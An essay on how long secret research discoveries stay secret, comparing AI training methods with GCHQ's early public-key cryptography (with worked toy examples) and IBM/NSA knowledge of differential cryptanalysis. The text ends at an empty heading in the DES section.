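# How long secret cryptographic and AI discoveries last before others find them

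## Secret discoveries and the ways they become known

Governments and companies keep some of their research secret. Sometimes an outsider makes the same discovery, and if the first holder later reveals that it had made the discovery earlier, historians can work out how long the secret lasted. The best-documented cases come from cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, where intelligence agencies did advanced mathematics in secret for decades and have since opened some of their files. How long such secrets last is now also a question for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies often withhold their training methods. The answer affects how much a company should spend on guarding a method and how far a government can count on a national lead.

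Researchers at IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, about 16 years before it reached the open literature in 1990. The technique attacks a cipher by tracking how a chosen difference between two messages carries through the encryption. The delay was much shorter for reasoning models, which are language models that learn through reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to write out long intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI released one, o1, in September 2024 but kept the training details secret. About four months later, on 22 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on its own comparable model, R1, and the method behind it.

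The 16 years start at a time when the holders already had the technique in private, while the four months start with OpenAI's public release of a product. OpenAI must have had its method working before then, so some of the gap between the two figures comes from their different starting points.

### Ideas and objects

Someone else can independently think of a secret idea, such as differential cryptanalysis. An object such as a cipher machine becomes known in other ways, for example when an enemy captures it. A file of model weights, the numbers that training sets inside an AI model and that a computer needs to run it, is like an object in this respect. A thief can copy the file, but nobody can arrive at that exact file just by thinking about the problem.

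*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the American research institute RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition includes model architectures, training recipes, the cheaper methods that developers apply to a model after its main training run, and tricks for running a finished model faster. It excludes weights, raw datasets, computing power and anything already public.

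Stealing an insight doesn't give the thief a model to run immediately, as stealing a weight file does. But the thief can use the insight in successive generations of models, if they have the chips, data and engineers to act on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had learnt the technique before its publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

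Model weights and insights are not entirely separate, since weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. Insights can also be very small. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

### Four ways a secret ends

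Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term shelf life for how long an insight "will remain differentially valuable". They ask whether the insight will stay relevant as the field moves on or be replaced by something better, and how long another party will take to discover it independently. They say some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years. Their definition leaves out theft because RAND's purpose is to help a company decide how much protection against theft an insight deserves. A history of secrets has to count theft as well, so here shelf life means the time from a secret discovery until a rival or the public has it, by whatever route, or until it stops being useful.

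A secret discovery can go out of date, or it can become known in four ways. In independent rediscovery, a second party finds the same thing without receiving it from the first. In a leak, the information gets out through a departing employee, a careless conversation, a stolen document or a spy. In reverse engineering, outsiders buy or query a product and study its behaviour to work out how its makers built it. In deliberate release, the holder chooses to disclose the discovery through a journal article, a patent or the opening of an archive.

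Only independent rediscovery gives much evidence of how hard an idea was to find. The date of a leak depends on the holder's security and the ambition of its enemies, so a well-guarded trivial trick may stay secret longer than a poorly guarded deep theorem. Reverse engineering depends on how much the product reveals. The date of a deliberate release depends on lawyers, ministers, or a company's wish for credit. An AI developer therefore can't use these dates to estimate how soon a rival would have found the same method unaided.

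One route can hide how long another would have taken. If a spy steals a secret in its third year, nobody will learn when outsiders would have found it. Product releases make it harder to tell independent discovery from disclosure, because a release shows that something can be done without showing how. A laboratory that sets out to build a reasoning model after seeing o1 may work out every step itself, but it knows that such a model is possible, which the first researchers did not. Equal performance also does not prove that a rival has the secret. Through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, a company can acquire some of the abilities of a competitor's model without learning how the competitor produced them.

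### Which dates to compare

A lag is the time between two dated events, and a secret discovery has at least five to choose from: someone has the idea; someone, perhaps a different person, turns it into a working method; the holder writes an internal report; an outsider publishes; and the holder officially admits to having been first.

Suppose that a mathematician at an intelligence agency thinks of a new kind of cipher in 1980. A colleague makes it work in 1983, and the two write it up in a classified report in 1984. A university researcher publishes a working version in 1990, and the agency acknowledges its own work in 1999. All of the following lags are correct:

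| From | To | Lag | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea (1980) | Open publication (1990) | 10 years | The holder's lead, counted as generously as possible |
| Working method (1983) | Open publication (1990) | 7 years | The lead on something usable |
| Internal report (1984) | Open publication (1990) | 6 years | The lead that documents can prove |
| Internal report (1984) | Official disclosure (1999) | 15 years | How long the agency kept quiet |

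The 15-year figure reflects the agency's habits, not how hard the cipher was to invent. The ten-year figure overstates the agency's lead because it compares a bare idea with a finished result. The seven-year figure comes closest to comparing like with like, though it still overstates the lead, because the university researcher also had the method working for a while before it appeared in print. The choice of figure also matters in real cases such as public-key encryption, which GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, discovered in the early 1970s and acknowledged only in 1997.

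A paper's publication date can be ambiguous because the paper may have more than one version. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) identified 3,382 papers that exist in two versions, typically an early draft in a public archive and a later one in a journal, and found that the versions were an average of 1.84 years apart. That gap hardly matters when the lag being measured is 16 years, but it could reverse the result when the lag is four months. In a fast-moving field, it therefore makes sense to use the date of the first public version.

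Dates for ideas deserve the most suspicion, since they often rest on the memories of people with a stake in having been first. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) suggested as a rule of thumb that when a biography says a scientist cared little about priority, there is a good chance it will describe a battle over priority a few pages later. He also pointed out that a published finding may go unnoticed until someone makes it again, so even open publication does not always make rivals aware of an idea.

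### Discoveries that happen more than once

Merton's interest in priority disputes grew out of the larger question of whether discoveries depend on particular people. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, according to AcaWiki's short summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Familiar examples of independent discovery include calculus, by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, by Darwin and Wallace. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once the preconditions for an invention are in place, someone will make it.

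Merton took this further in 1961. The essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his paper's central claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", where "multiples" are discoveries that several people make independently. On this view, a discovery made by only one person needs explaining, and the usual explanation is that publication stopped others from making it too. In the historian of science John Hedley Brooke's summary, one of Merton's better arguments is that scientists behave as if others were close behind them, and their anxiety about priority suggests that others often are.

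One of Merton's examples is very close to a secret discovery. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, left many of his findings unpublished. They remained unknown after his death, and other people rediscovered them.

Cavendish's papers are valuable evidence on whether discoveries are inevitable, which is otherwise hard to test. *Progression of the Inevitable* says that a convincing proof would require running history more than once and getting the same result each time. Publication normally rules that out, because the people best able to make a discovery read about it and turn to something else. When the first finder keeps quiet, those people keep searching, which creates something like a second run of history.

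Matt Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on innovation, that the lists show only that independent discovery can happen. Ogburn and Thomas searched for multiples rather than surveying all ideas and counting the share with more than one discoverer, so their 148 cases could be a large fraction of all discoveries or a tiny one.

Studies that count how often researchers duplicate each other's work get low figures. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 American academics that Clancy describes, 1.2 per cent said someone had already anticipated their current project. Assuming the average project was half finished, Clancy puts the chance of being beaten at about 2.5 per cent per project. Structural biologists, who map the shapes of proteins, deposit their finished models in a shared databank before publication, which makes duplicated work unusually easy to see. They duplicated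 work on 2.9 per cent of proteins.

Clancy then turns these figures into a rediscovery rate, the chance per year that another group independently makes the same discovery. If a typical paper had never been written and the rate stayed constant at 2 per cent a year, the chance that nobody had made its discovery after 20 years would be 0.98 to the power of 20, or 67 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would be 54 per cent.

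The secrets that intelligence agencies and AI companies guard are seldom typical, however, because many people work on important problems. In the protein data, the most popular cluster of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. As an illustration, Clancy supposes that an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, which lowers its chance of going unfound for 20 years to 12 per cent. He expects rediscovery to be least likely for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people were looking for them.

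Li and colleagues used a different method and reached a conclusion closer to Merton's. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier work, so that later researchers cited the new paper and stopped citing its main source. When several of these papers had displaced the same source, they counted them as one multiple discovery. Merton's theory went with a Poisson distribution, which would fit if every discovery had roughly the same expected number of finders. In both their data and Merton's own 264 cases, a few discoveries had far more finders than that model allows. Li and colleagues still agree with Merton about the inevitability of discoveries. One weakness of their method is that two papers can displace the same source without making the same discovery, and even when they do make the same discovery, it is hard to establish that they made it independently. One of their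 examples is the double helix of DNA, which they credit to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as well as to James Watson and Francis Crick. Watson and Crick had seen data from Franklin's laboratory before they finished their model, so this case is partly one of leakage.

If the number of people pursuing an idea varies as much as this long tail suggests, how long one secret lasted is a poor guide to how long another will. Merton conceded that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has identified because the record usually omits people who worked on a problem and failed.

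The closest large-scale parallel to official secrecy is the isolation of whole scientific communities, and rediscovery looks slow in such cases. Clancy reports that during the First World War the share of scientists' citations going to work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent from its pre-war level, and that the topics of papers on the two sides drifted further apart each year. The Cold War separation lasted longer. When Soviet mathematics opened up around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learnt that mathematicians there had done a great deal of work on similar questions. Some important results may still have crossed the Iron Curtain, so the episode cannot be used to estimate a rate of rediscovery.

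### The cases that never reach the record

Historians can study only the secret discoveries that have become known, which distorts any average they calculate. Suppose an agency made ten discoveries in 1980 and kept them all secret. By 2020, outsiders have rediscovered four of them, after 4, 6, 10 and 16 years. The agency admits to those four to get the credit, since secrecy no longer protects them, but says nothing about the other six. A historian writing in 2020 sees four cases and calculates that secrets last nine years on average. The other six have already lasted 40 years each, so the average for all ten is at least 27.6 years and the median is at least 40.

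Statisticians have good methods for cases that have not ended yet, such as patients still alive when a medical trial closes. Those methods require a count of such cases, and the number of discoveries that are still secret is not public.

The record also misses some very short-lived secrets, which creates a bias in the other direction, though probably a smaller one. If an academic publishes a technique a month after an agency finds it, the agency has little reason ever to mention its lead. We cannot tell from the known cases which bias is larger, but leaving out a 40-year secret changes the average far more than leaving out a one-month secret. Known cases therefore probably understate how long secrets last.

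The record for AI is also very short. A method that a company has withheld since September 2024 had been secret for only about two years by October 2026, and outsiders cannot count how many such methods exist.

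## Public-key cryptography, found at GCHQ and again in the open, 1970 to 1978

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, such as the settings of a cipher machine or a tape of random numbers. The same key encrypted and decrypted the message, so the key had to travel by a route that no enemy could watch. This key-distribution problem gets worse quickly as a network grows. If every pair of users needs its own key, 10 users need 45 keys and 1,000 users need 499,500.

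British officers began to worry about delivering cryptographic keys in the late 1960s. Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, an extract from his popular history of codes, says they expected small, cheap radios to keep every soldier in constant contact with his officer. Delivering keys was already expensive, and all those radios would need them too. At the start of 1969 the military asked James Ellis to look for a way to cope. Ellis was a cryptographer in the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the part of GCHQ that protected British communications.

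GCHQ called the solution non-secret encryption, but it is now known as public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user, and a private key, which the user keeps secret and which is the only key that can decrypt them. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares the public key to a padlock. Alice collects one of Bob's open padlocks from the post office and uses it to lock a box that only Bob's key can open.

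### Ellis's proof that it was possible

In his 1987 memoir *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone, himself included, thought secure communication was clearly impossible unless the two sides shared a secret or the recipient had some other advantage over an eavesdropper, so nobody looked for an alternative.

Ellis changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone Laboratories report from October 1944. Its unnamed author suggested protecting a telephone call by having the recipient feed loud noise into the line while the sender spoke. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient would know what noise he had added and could subtract it. The scheme suited only short metal lines, and nobody put it to practical use. It interested Ellis because an eavesdropper could know everything about the system, and even own an identical terminal, without being able to listen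 in. If the eavesdropper added his own noise, he would only block the call and give himself away. The recipient could understand the message because he had taken part in encrypting it.

Ellis then asked whether ordinary encrypted text could work in the same way. The question came to him in bed one night, and he says the proof took a few minutes. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970), a classified CESG report from that January, treats every cipher machine as a look-up table that lists an output for each possible input. Such a table would usually be far too big to build, but it describes exactly what the machine does. His system has three tables, and the enemy may have copies of all of them.

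A toy version with only three possible keys and three possible messages shows how the system works. The first table turns the recipient's private number into a public one: 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, and 3 becomes 2. The sender uses the second table to encrypt, choosing the column that matches the public number:

| Message | Public number 1 | Public number 2 | Public number 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
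| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the recipient picks the private number 2. The first table turns it into 1, which he sends openly. To send message 2, the sender looks it up in the second table's column for public number 1, finds 3, and sends that. The third table has a column for each private number, and its column for 2 reverses the column the sender used. The recipient looks up 3 there and reads off message 2.

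The eavesdropper has seen the 1 and the 3. In a table this small, he can find the message at once by reading down the column. But if messages are 100 bits long, or about 20 letters, he would have to search a column of 2¹⁰⁰ entries in random order, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Working out the private number instead would mean searching the first table, which can be just as long. Ellis concluded that the eavesdropper's work would be the smaller of the number of possible messages and the number of possible keys, and that the designer could make both as large as necessary.

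Ellis himself raised the obvious objection that the enemy can't make 2¹⁰⁰ trials, yet the legitimate users are supposed to have a device with 2²⁰⁰ entries. He replied that he wasn't proposing to build the tables. If a table with the right properties can exist without contradiction, there is some hope of finding a practical process that gives the same results. He called his result an existence theorem and warned that the gap between showing that something is possible and doing it "can be immense". The Bell report had already given Ellis an existence proof in a wider sense, evidence that something can be done without an account of how. It described a scheme nobody could use, but it convinced him that the problem was worth working on.

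He also suggested looking for a process that was easy to carry out but could be reversed only by someone who knew how a particular number had been made. Attempts along these lines had at times seemed "tantalisingly near to success". Ellis left the search to others because, as he later wrote, his number theory was weak. His colleague Richard Walton told Singh that GCHQ's experts agreed with the argument but couldn't think of a way to put it into practice.

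### Cocks finds a method in 1973

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973. He had a Cambridge background in number theory and knew very little about encryption. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's idea as a curiosity. Cocks told Singh that he found a solution that day in no more than half an hour. He started from the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard.

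*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 20 November 1973) describes the method in a few lines. Real use needs very large primes, but 7 and 11 are enough to show the steps. "Mod 77" means the remainder after division by 77.

1. The recipient secretly picks the primes P = 7 and Q = 11, multiplies them, and sends the product, N = 77, to the sender. Neither prime may divide the other minus one, and here 7 does not divide 10 and 11 does not divide 6.
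2. The sender's message is the number 5. She raises it to the power N and keeps the remainder: 5⁷⁷ mod 77 = 3. She sends 3.
3. The recipient prepares two decoding numbers from the primes. He needs a number that, multiplied by 7, leaves 1 on division by 10, and 3 works because 7 × 3 = 21. He also needs a number that, multiplied by 11, leaves 1 on division by 6, and 5 works because 11 × 5 = 55.
4. He calculates 3³ mod 11 = 27 mod 11 = 5, and 3⁵ mod 7 = 243 mod 7 = 5. The only number from 0 to 76 that leaves 5 on division by both 11 and 7 is 5, so he has the message.

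The method works because of a theorem of Fermat's. Raising a number to the power of a prime, such as 11, doesn't change its remainder on division by that prime. So 5⁷⁷, which equals (5¹¹)⁷, leaves the same remainder as 5⁷ on division by 11. Cubing 5⁷ gives 5²¹, which leaves the same remainder as 5, because the remainders of powers of 5 repeat every ten steps. The same reasoning works for 7. An eavesdropper who sees 77 and the encoded message, 3, can't calculate the decoding numbers without knowing the two primes.

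Small numbers such as 77 are easy to factorise, so the security depends on the size of N. Cocks estimated that the legitimate users' work would grow as the second or third power of the logarithm of N, while an interceptor's would grow as the fourth root of N. If N has 200 digits, the cube of its natural logarithm is about 100 million, and its fourth root is about 1 followed by 50 zeros.

Cocks's cipher is a special case of the RSA cipher that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a few years later. In RSA the recipient publishes N and a separate encrypting exponent, e. He keeps a decrypting exponent, d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1), which is 60 in this example. Cocks's cipher sets e equal to N, which is 77 here. That makes d equal to 53, because 77 × 53 = 4,081, which is 1 more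 than a multiple of 60. The recipient then calculates 3⁵³ mod 77 and gets 5. Cocks's decoding numbers, 3 and 5, are the remainders when 53 is divided by 10 and by 6, so he was doing the same calculation in two smaller pieces.

In his history, Ellis calls the differences superficial and notes that RSA users later adopted the two-piece calculation to save time. But RSA has a practical advantage, because its users can choose a small e to make encryption faster. With e = 7, the sender raises 5 to the power 7 instead of 77. Ellis also noticed how closely Cocks had followed the 1970 model. The private number is the pair of primes, the public number is their product, and multiplication replaces the first table.

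### Williamson's two schemes

In early 1974 Cocks explained his method to Malcolm Williamson, an old school friend who had recently joined GCHQ. Williamson didn't believe it and, according to Singh, broke the rules by taking the problem home, where he spent five hours looking for a mistake and came up with another scheme instead.

*Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 21 January 1974) describes an exchange in which the message crosses three times. In a physical version, the sender locks a box with her own padlock and sends it. The recipient adds his padlock and sends the box back, she removes hers and sends it again, and he removes his. The box is always locked in transit, and neither of them sends a key. The same method works with numbers because raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order.

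Williamson wrote his scheme in terms of sequences from an electronic shift register, but Ellis restates it in ordinary remainders. In a small example, the publicly known modulus is the prime 23 and the message is 2. The sender secretly chooses the exponent 3 and the recipient chooses 5.

1. The sender calculates 2³ mod 23 and transmits 8.
2. The recipient calculates 8⁵ mod 23 and transmits 16.
3. The sender removes her exponent by raising 16 to the power 15, because 3 × 15 = 45, which leaves 1 on division by 22. She transmits the result, 9.
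4. The recipient removes his exponent by raising 9 to the power 9, because 5 × 9 is also 45. He gets 2.

The interceptor sees 8, 16 and 9. He could read the message if he could work out what power of a known base each number was. Williamson called this the distance problem, and mathematicians now call it finding a discrete logarithm. It is easy with a modulus of 23 and apparently very hard with a large one, though Williamson had no proof that it was hard. He also noted that his scheme sent three bits for every bit of message, compared with two in Cocks's.

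His later scheme is simpler, and the two sides use it to agree on a key instead of sending a message. Both know a base and a modulus, say 5 and 23. One chooses 3 and transmits 5³ mod 23 = 10. The other chooses 5 and transmits 5⁵ mod 23 = 20. The first then computes 20³ mod 23, the second computes 10⁵ mod 23, and both get 19, which is the key. If the numbers are large, an eavesdropper who has seen both transmitted values can't easily find the key. *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), written on 10 August 1976, describes this method, which is now known as Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

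### The same discoveries in the open

In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, thought of a way for two strangers to agree on a key. One sends a large number of small encrypted puzzles, each containing a different key and a label. The other solves one at random and replies with its label, so that both know which key to use. An eavesdropper, who doesn't know which puzzle was solved, has to solve half of them on average. That wasn't enough extra work to make the scheme practical, and it didn't appear in a journal until 1978. But like Ellis, Merkle had seen that the two sides didn't need to share a secret beforehand. He went on to work with Martin Hellman at Stanford University.

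Whitfield Diffie, Hellman's other collaborator, cared about "an individual's privacy as opposed to government secrecy", in his words as quoted in Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre. Diffie and Hellman presented the idea of public-key encryption at the National Computer Conference in New York in June 1976. To solve the key-distribution problem for a computer network with many users, they proposed giving each user a public procedure for encrypting and a secret one for decrypting. They did not yet know how to make such a pair of procedures, so they were about where Ellis had been in January 1970.

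Ellis read Diffie and Hellman's work. In a classified paper that July, Bomgardner says, he confirmed that their idea could work but thought they had little notion of how to achieve it. About a month later they had a practical method, the same key exchange that Williamson was writing up at about that time. They published it in November 1976 in *New Directions in Cryptography*. The open literature still had no cipher in which one key encrypts and another decrypts. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman supplied one in an MIT memorandum dated 4 April 1977, and a journal published it in February 1978. They worked from Diffie and Hellman's statement of the problem, as Cocks had worked from Ellis's.

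The academics found the key exchange before the RSA method, the reverse of the order at GCHQ. This makes a leak less likely, since outsiders working from stolen reports would have had Cocks's cipher from the start. Singh describes the academic discovery as wholly independent, and Bomgardner calls the Stanford disclosures "coincidental and inadvertent".

The academics also had some ideas that GCHQ had not. In October 1977, Merkle and Hellman presented a cipher based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a set add up to a given total. Ellis says nobody in the closed community had thought of it, though he adds that its security was weak.

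### How long each secret lasted

Ellis's history dates the secret reports and the open papers, so we can calculate the lag for each pair. Its text puts Diffie and Hellman's first paper in April 1976, but its reference list and Bomgardner both point to the June conference.

| Result | Secret report | First open version | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
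| Cipher that relies on factorising | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The second lag is a little over four years if it runs to the journal article in February 1978. Ellis names no open counterpart to Williamson's three-pass exchange, so there is no lag to calculate for it.

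The three-month lead is doubtful because Williamson had probably thought of the key exchange some time before he wrote it up. Ellis says that Williamson produced it after the three-pass scheme and published it, within GCHQ, "much later than he thought of it", but gives no date. Williamson must therefore have had the idea between late January 1974 and August 1976, which puts his lead over Diffie and Hellman's publication between three months and two years ten months. Williamson described his 1976 paper as a "much-delayed response" to other people's calculations of what the equipment would cost, which fits Ellis's memory. Ellis had also described the method to colleagues so often that some of them credited him with it.

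Singh writes that Williamson discovered the key exchange during those five hours at home early in 1974, but the paper dated that January contains the three-pass scheme, not the exchange. Singh seems to have confused the two. The documents support only a three-month lead for Williamson, and even that is too long, since Diffie and Hellman had their method before November.

All three secrets ended within ten months of each other, although GCHQ had written them down over more than six years. This is probably because outsiders took little interest in the problem until the mid-1970s and then solved it quickly. If each secret had instead had its own small, steady chance of rediscovery every year, such close timing would be unlikely. The three lags are therefore closer to one observation than to three, and they mostly measure how early GCHQ wrote each report relative to that burst of outside work.

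GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's report to Cocks's method, while researchers outside took ten months to get from the June conference to the MIT memorandum. GCHQ could show the problem only to people it had already cleared, and for three years none of them approached it as a number theorist would. The difficulty of the mathematics doesn't seem to explain the delay, since Cocks needed only half an hour once someone had told him the problem. Singh adds that Cocks may have benefited from not knowing how many others had failed.

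### Why GCHQ did not use it

Singh says the computers of the early 1970s were too slow to use Cocks's method in a reasonable time. Williamson's 1976 paper supports this only in part. He guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He planned to add the key directly to the message, so at Ellis's rate of 100 bits for 20 letters, those bits would encrypt about 320 letters. But he also thought that special hardware could reach the speed of a telegraph, and he concluded that GCHQ could build a working system with existing technology. The method looks faster still if the users exchange only a short key and encrypt the message with a fast conventional cipher, as people do today.

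Williamson worried more about security. He wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption" because he couldn't prove that his own method was safe, though he admitted that nobody could prove ordinary ciphers safe either. An agency that protects military traffic has good reason to be cautious about a new kind of cipher that its own inventor doubts, but the paper doesn't show how much his doubts influenced his managers.

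Ellis set out to solve key distribution, and his 1970 report on non-secret encryption mentions setting keys remotely as "one very profitable use" for such a system. This contradicts the security writer Bruce Schneier, who argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) that the British did not think of their discovery as a solution to key management, because armies hand out keys through the chain of command and have no need to talk privately to strangers. His claim that the British didn't think of digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message, is better supported. He is probably also right that business and personal communication gave the academics a stronger reason to develop public-key cryptography.

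GCHQ did not patent the methods either. Singh reports that its managers ruled out a patent in the early 1970s because it would have revealed the work and it was unclear whether anyone could patent mathematics. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to go public and block it, but senior managers overruled him. In 1996 RSA Data Security, the company that sold RSA products, was sold for $200 million.

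GCHQ may have made some use of the work later. Ellis's history explicitly leaves out "specific applications" of non-secret encryption, so the lack of any mention there is not evidence that there were none.

### The disclosure in 1997 and the doubts about it

The NSA knew about the British work by 15 October 1976, when Andrew Arenth, of its communications-security organisation, wrote a memorandum headed "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". According to Bomgardner's summary, Arenth credited Williamson's 1974 paper with the idea of basing non-secret encryption on logarithms over a finite field, and concluded that Diffie and Hellman had made the idea public. Another NSA mathematician, Robert Kibler, worried in 1979 that public-key ciphers would give the agency's codebreakers harder systems to attack.

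Diffie later heard a rumour of the British work, probably through the NSA in Singh's view, and in September 1982 he went to Cheltenham to ask Ellis about it. Accounts of their conversation differ. In Singh's, Ellis hesitated and then said that Diffie's side had done "much more with it than we did". In a classified memorandum that month, Ellis wrote that when asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, he replied that Diffie had invented it. Ellis had a reason to look discreet to his employers, and Singh's account appeared 17 years after the conversation. Either way, part of the secret had leaked by 1982, but the academics had already published everything important.

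GCHQ kept its earlier discovery secret for another 15 years. Walton told Singh that managers considered announcing it in 1984, partly to win the trust of customers outside the military and diplomatic world, but dropped the plan in the uproar over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright. Ellis wrote in his history that agencies generally reveal such things for the sake of historical accuracy, once it is clear that further secrecy would bring no benefit.

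CESG put Ellis's history on its website in December 1997, on the 1st according to Schneier. Ellis had died on 25 November. On 16 December the cryptographer Matt Blaze, in a mailing-list post titled *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, called Ellis's paper the most interesting he had seen in a while. The disclosure came almost 28 years after Ellis's first report and more than 20 years after Diffie and Hellman published theirs.

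GCHQ stood to gain reputation from its account, and the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson publicly questioned whether it was true. The evidence is uneven. Arenth's memorandum, written in another country more than 20 years before GCHQ claimed any credit, supports the account of Williamson's work, but the dates before 1976 for Ellis and Cocks rest mainly on GCHQ's own papers. GCHQ didn't publish Ellis's original 1970 reports, one on digital and one on analogue encryption, until March 2016 (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*; Baker 2016, *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*). The form of Cocks's method is mildly reassuring, because someone inventing a precedent for RSA later would have had little reason to make the exponent depend on N and lose RSA's most convenient feature.

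The people best placed to dispute GCHQ's claims have mostly accepted them. Schneier wrote in 1998 that experts believed the claims, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts the British work as a parallel invention. In 2010 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers named the GCHQ work one of its milestones.

### Did the NSA have it first?

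Several people have claimed that the NSA found public-key cryptography in the 1960s, before GCHQ. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin collected the evidence in *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*. He reports that Bobby Inman, while director of the NSA, said the agency had the technique a decade before Diffie and Hellman. Inman offered no evidence for this.

Jim Frazer, who had recently retired from a senior post at the NSA, made a more specific claim at a conference in 1993. He said that the agency's invention grew out of National Security Action Memorandum 160. President Kennedy signed this order in June 1962 to put locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could fire them without authority. Gus Simmons, a specialist in the control of nuclear weapons, nodded in agreement, but he had just told the same audience that he learnt about public-key cryptography from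 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. He may have known about it earlier and been unable to say so, but Bellovin didn't get that impression.

Blaze then obtained the memorandum and a partly censored note by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Public-key cryptography does not appear in the released parts of either document. Bellovin pointed to a statement that the equipment would deter unauthorised use by the troops who held the weapons. He suspected that the government wanted to be able to prove who had given an order, which a digital signature can do. But a lock that simply stops people from firing would also deter them, so the statement is weak evidence.

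Bellovin's later research weakened the link further. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), he found no need for public-key methods in the locks and no hint that they used any. Recent lock codes had only 6 or 12 digits, much too short for any known public-key system. Engineers built a prototype public-key lock in the late 1980s, but the military didn't deploy it. Bellovin called the British claim better documented and asked whether the NSA might have invented digital signatures, which GCHQ had not.

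Another possible sign of an earlier American discovery is the NSA's STU-III secure telephone, which used public-key methods. Bellovin thinks the agency is unlikely to have trusted new mathematics with top-secret calls without years of study. He had heard that the project began in the mid-1970s, but the earliest date he could find in a published source was 1983. By then the NSA had had at least six years to study the British and the open work, so it could have developed the telephone without an earlier discovery of its own.

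Arenth's memorandum of October 1976 counts against the NSA claim. He was assessing the damage from the Stanford papers for the NSA, and he traced the idea to Williamson's paper, not to anything American. The memorandum isn't conclusive, because he may not have known about a closely guarded project in another part of the agency. If Frazer was right that the NSA had the idea in the mid-1960s, it stayed out of the open literature for about a decade, rather than the six years and five months that the British papers show.

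## Differential cryptanalysis, known in secret by 1974 and published in 1990

The claim that the NSA was the first to discover public-key cryptography rests on hints. The secret discovery of differential cryptanalysis in the same period is much better documented, because one of the people who kept the secret later published what his team had known.

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between a cash machine and a central computer, so that a thief couldn't tap the line, record the message that tells the machine to pay out, and replay it. IBM's team designed a cipher, and in 1977 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). While designing it, the team discovered differential cryptanalysis, which they called the T attack. They strengthened the cipher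 against the attack and kept the attack secret.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) is the fullest inside account. Coppersmith, a mathematician on the IBM team, helped design the parts of DES that resist the attack, and he warns readers that he has strong opinions about its history.

### DES in outline

DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and puts them through 16 rounds. In each round, a scrambling function takes one half and 48 of the key bits and produces 32 bits, which the cipher combines with the other half. The halves swap places before the next round.

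DES combines bits with an operation called exclusive or (XOR), which gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ and a 0 where they match. For example, 1100 XOR 1010 is 0110. XORing a message with a key flips the message bits wherever the key has a 1.

The scrambling function contains eight look-up tables called S-boxes. Each one takes in six bits, made by combining six message bits with six key bits, and outputs four. Neighbouring S-boxes share two message bits. The function then rearranges the 32 output bits in a fixed pattern, so a change in one S-box affects several others in the next round. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that isn't linear. Without them, an attacker could write the whole cipher as linear equations and solve them for the key. NBS published all the tables, so only the key is secret.

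### How the attack works

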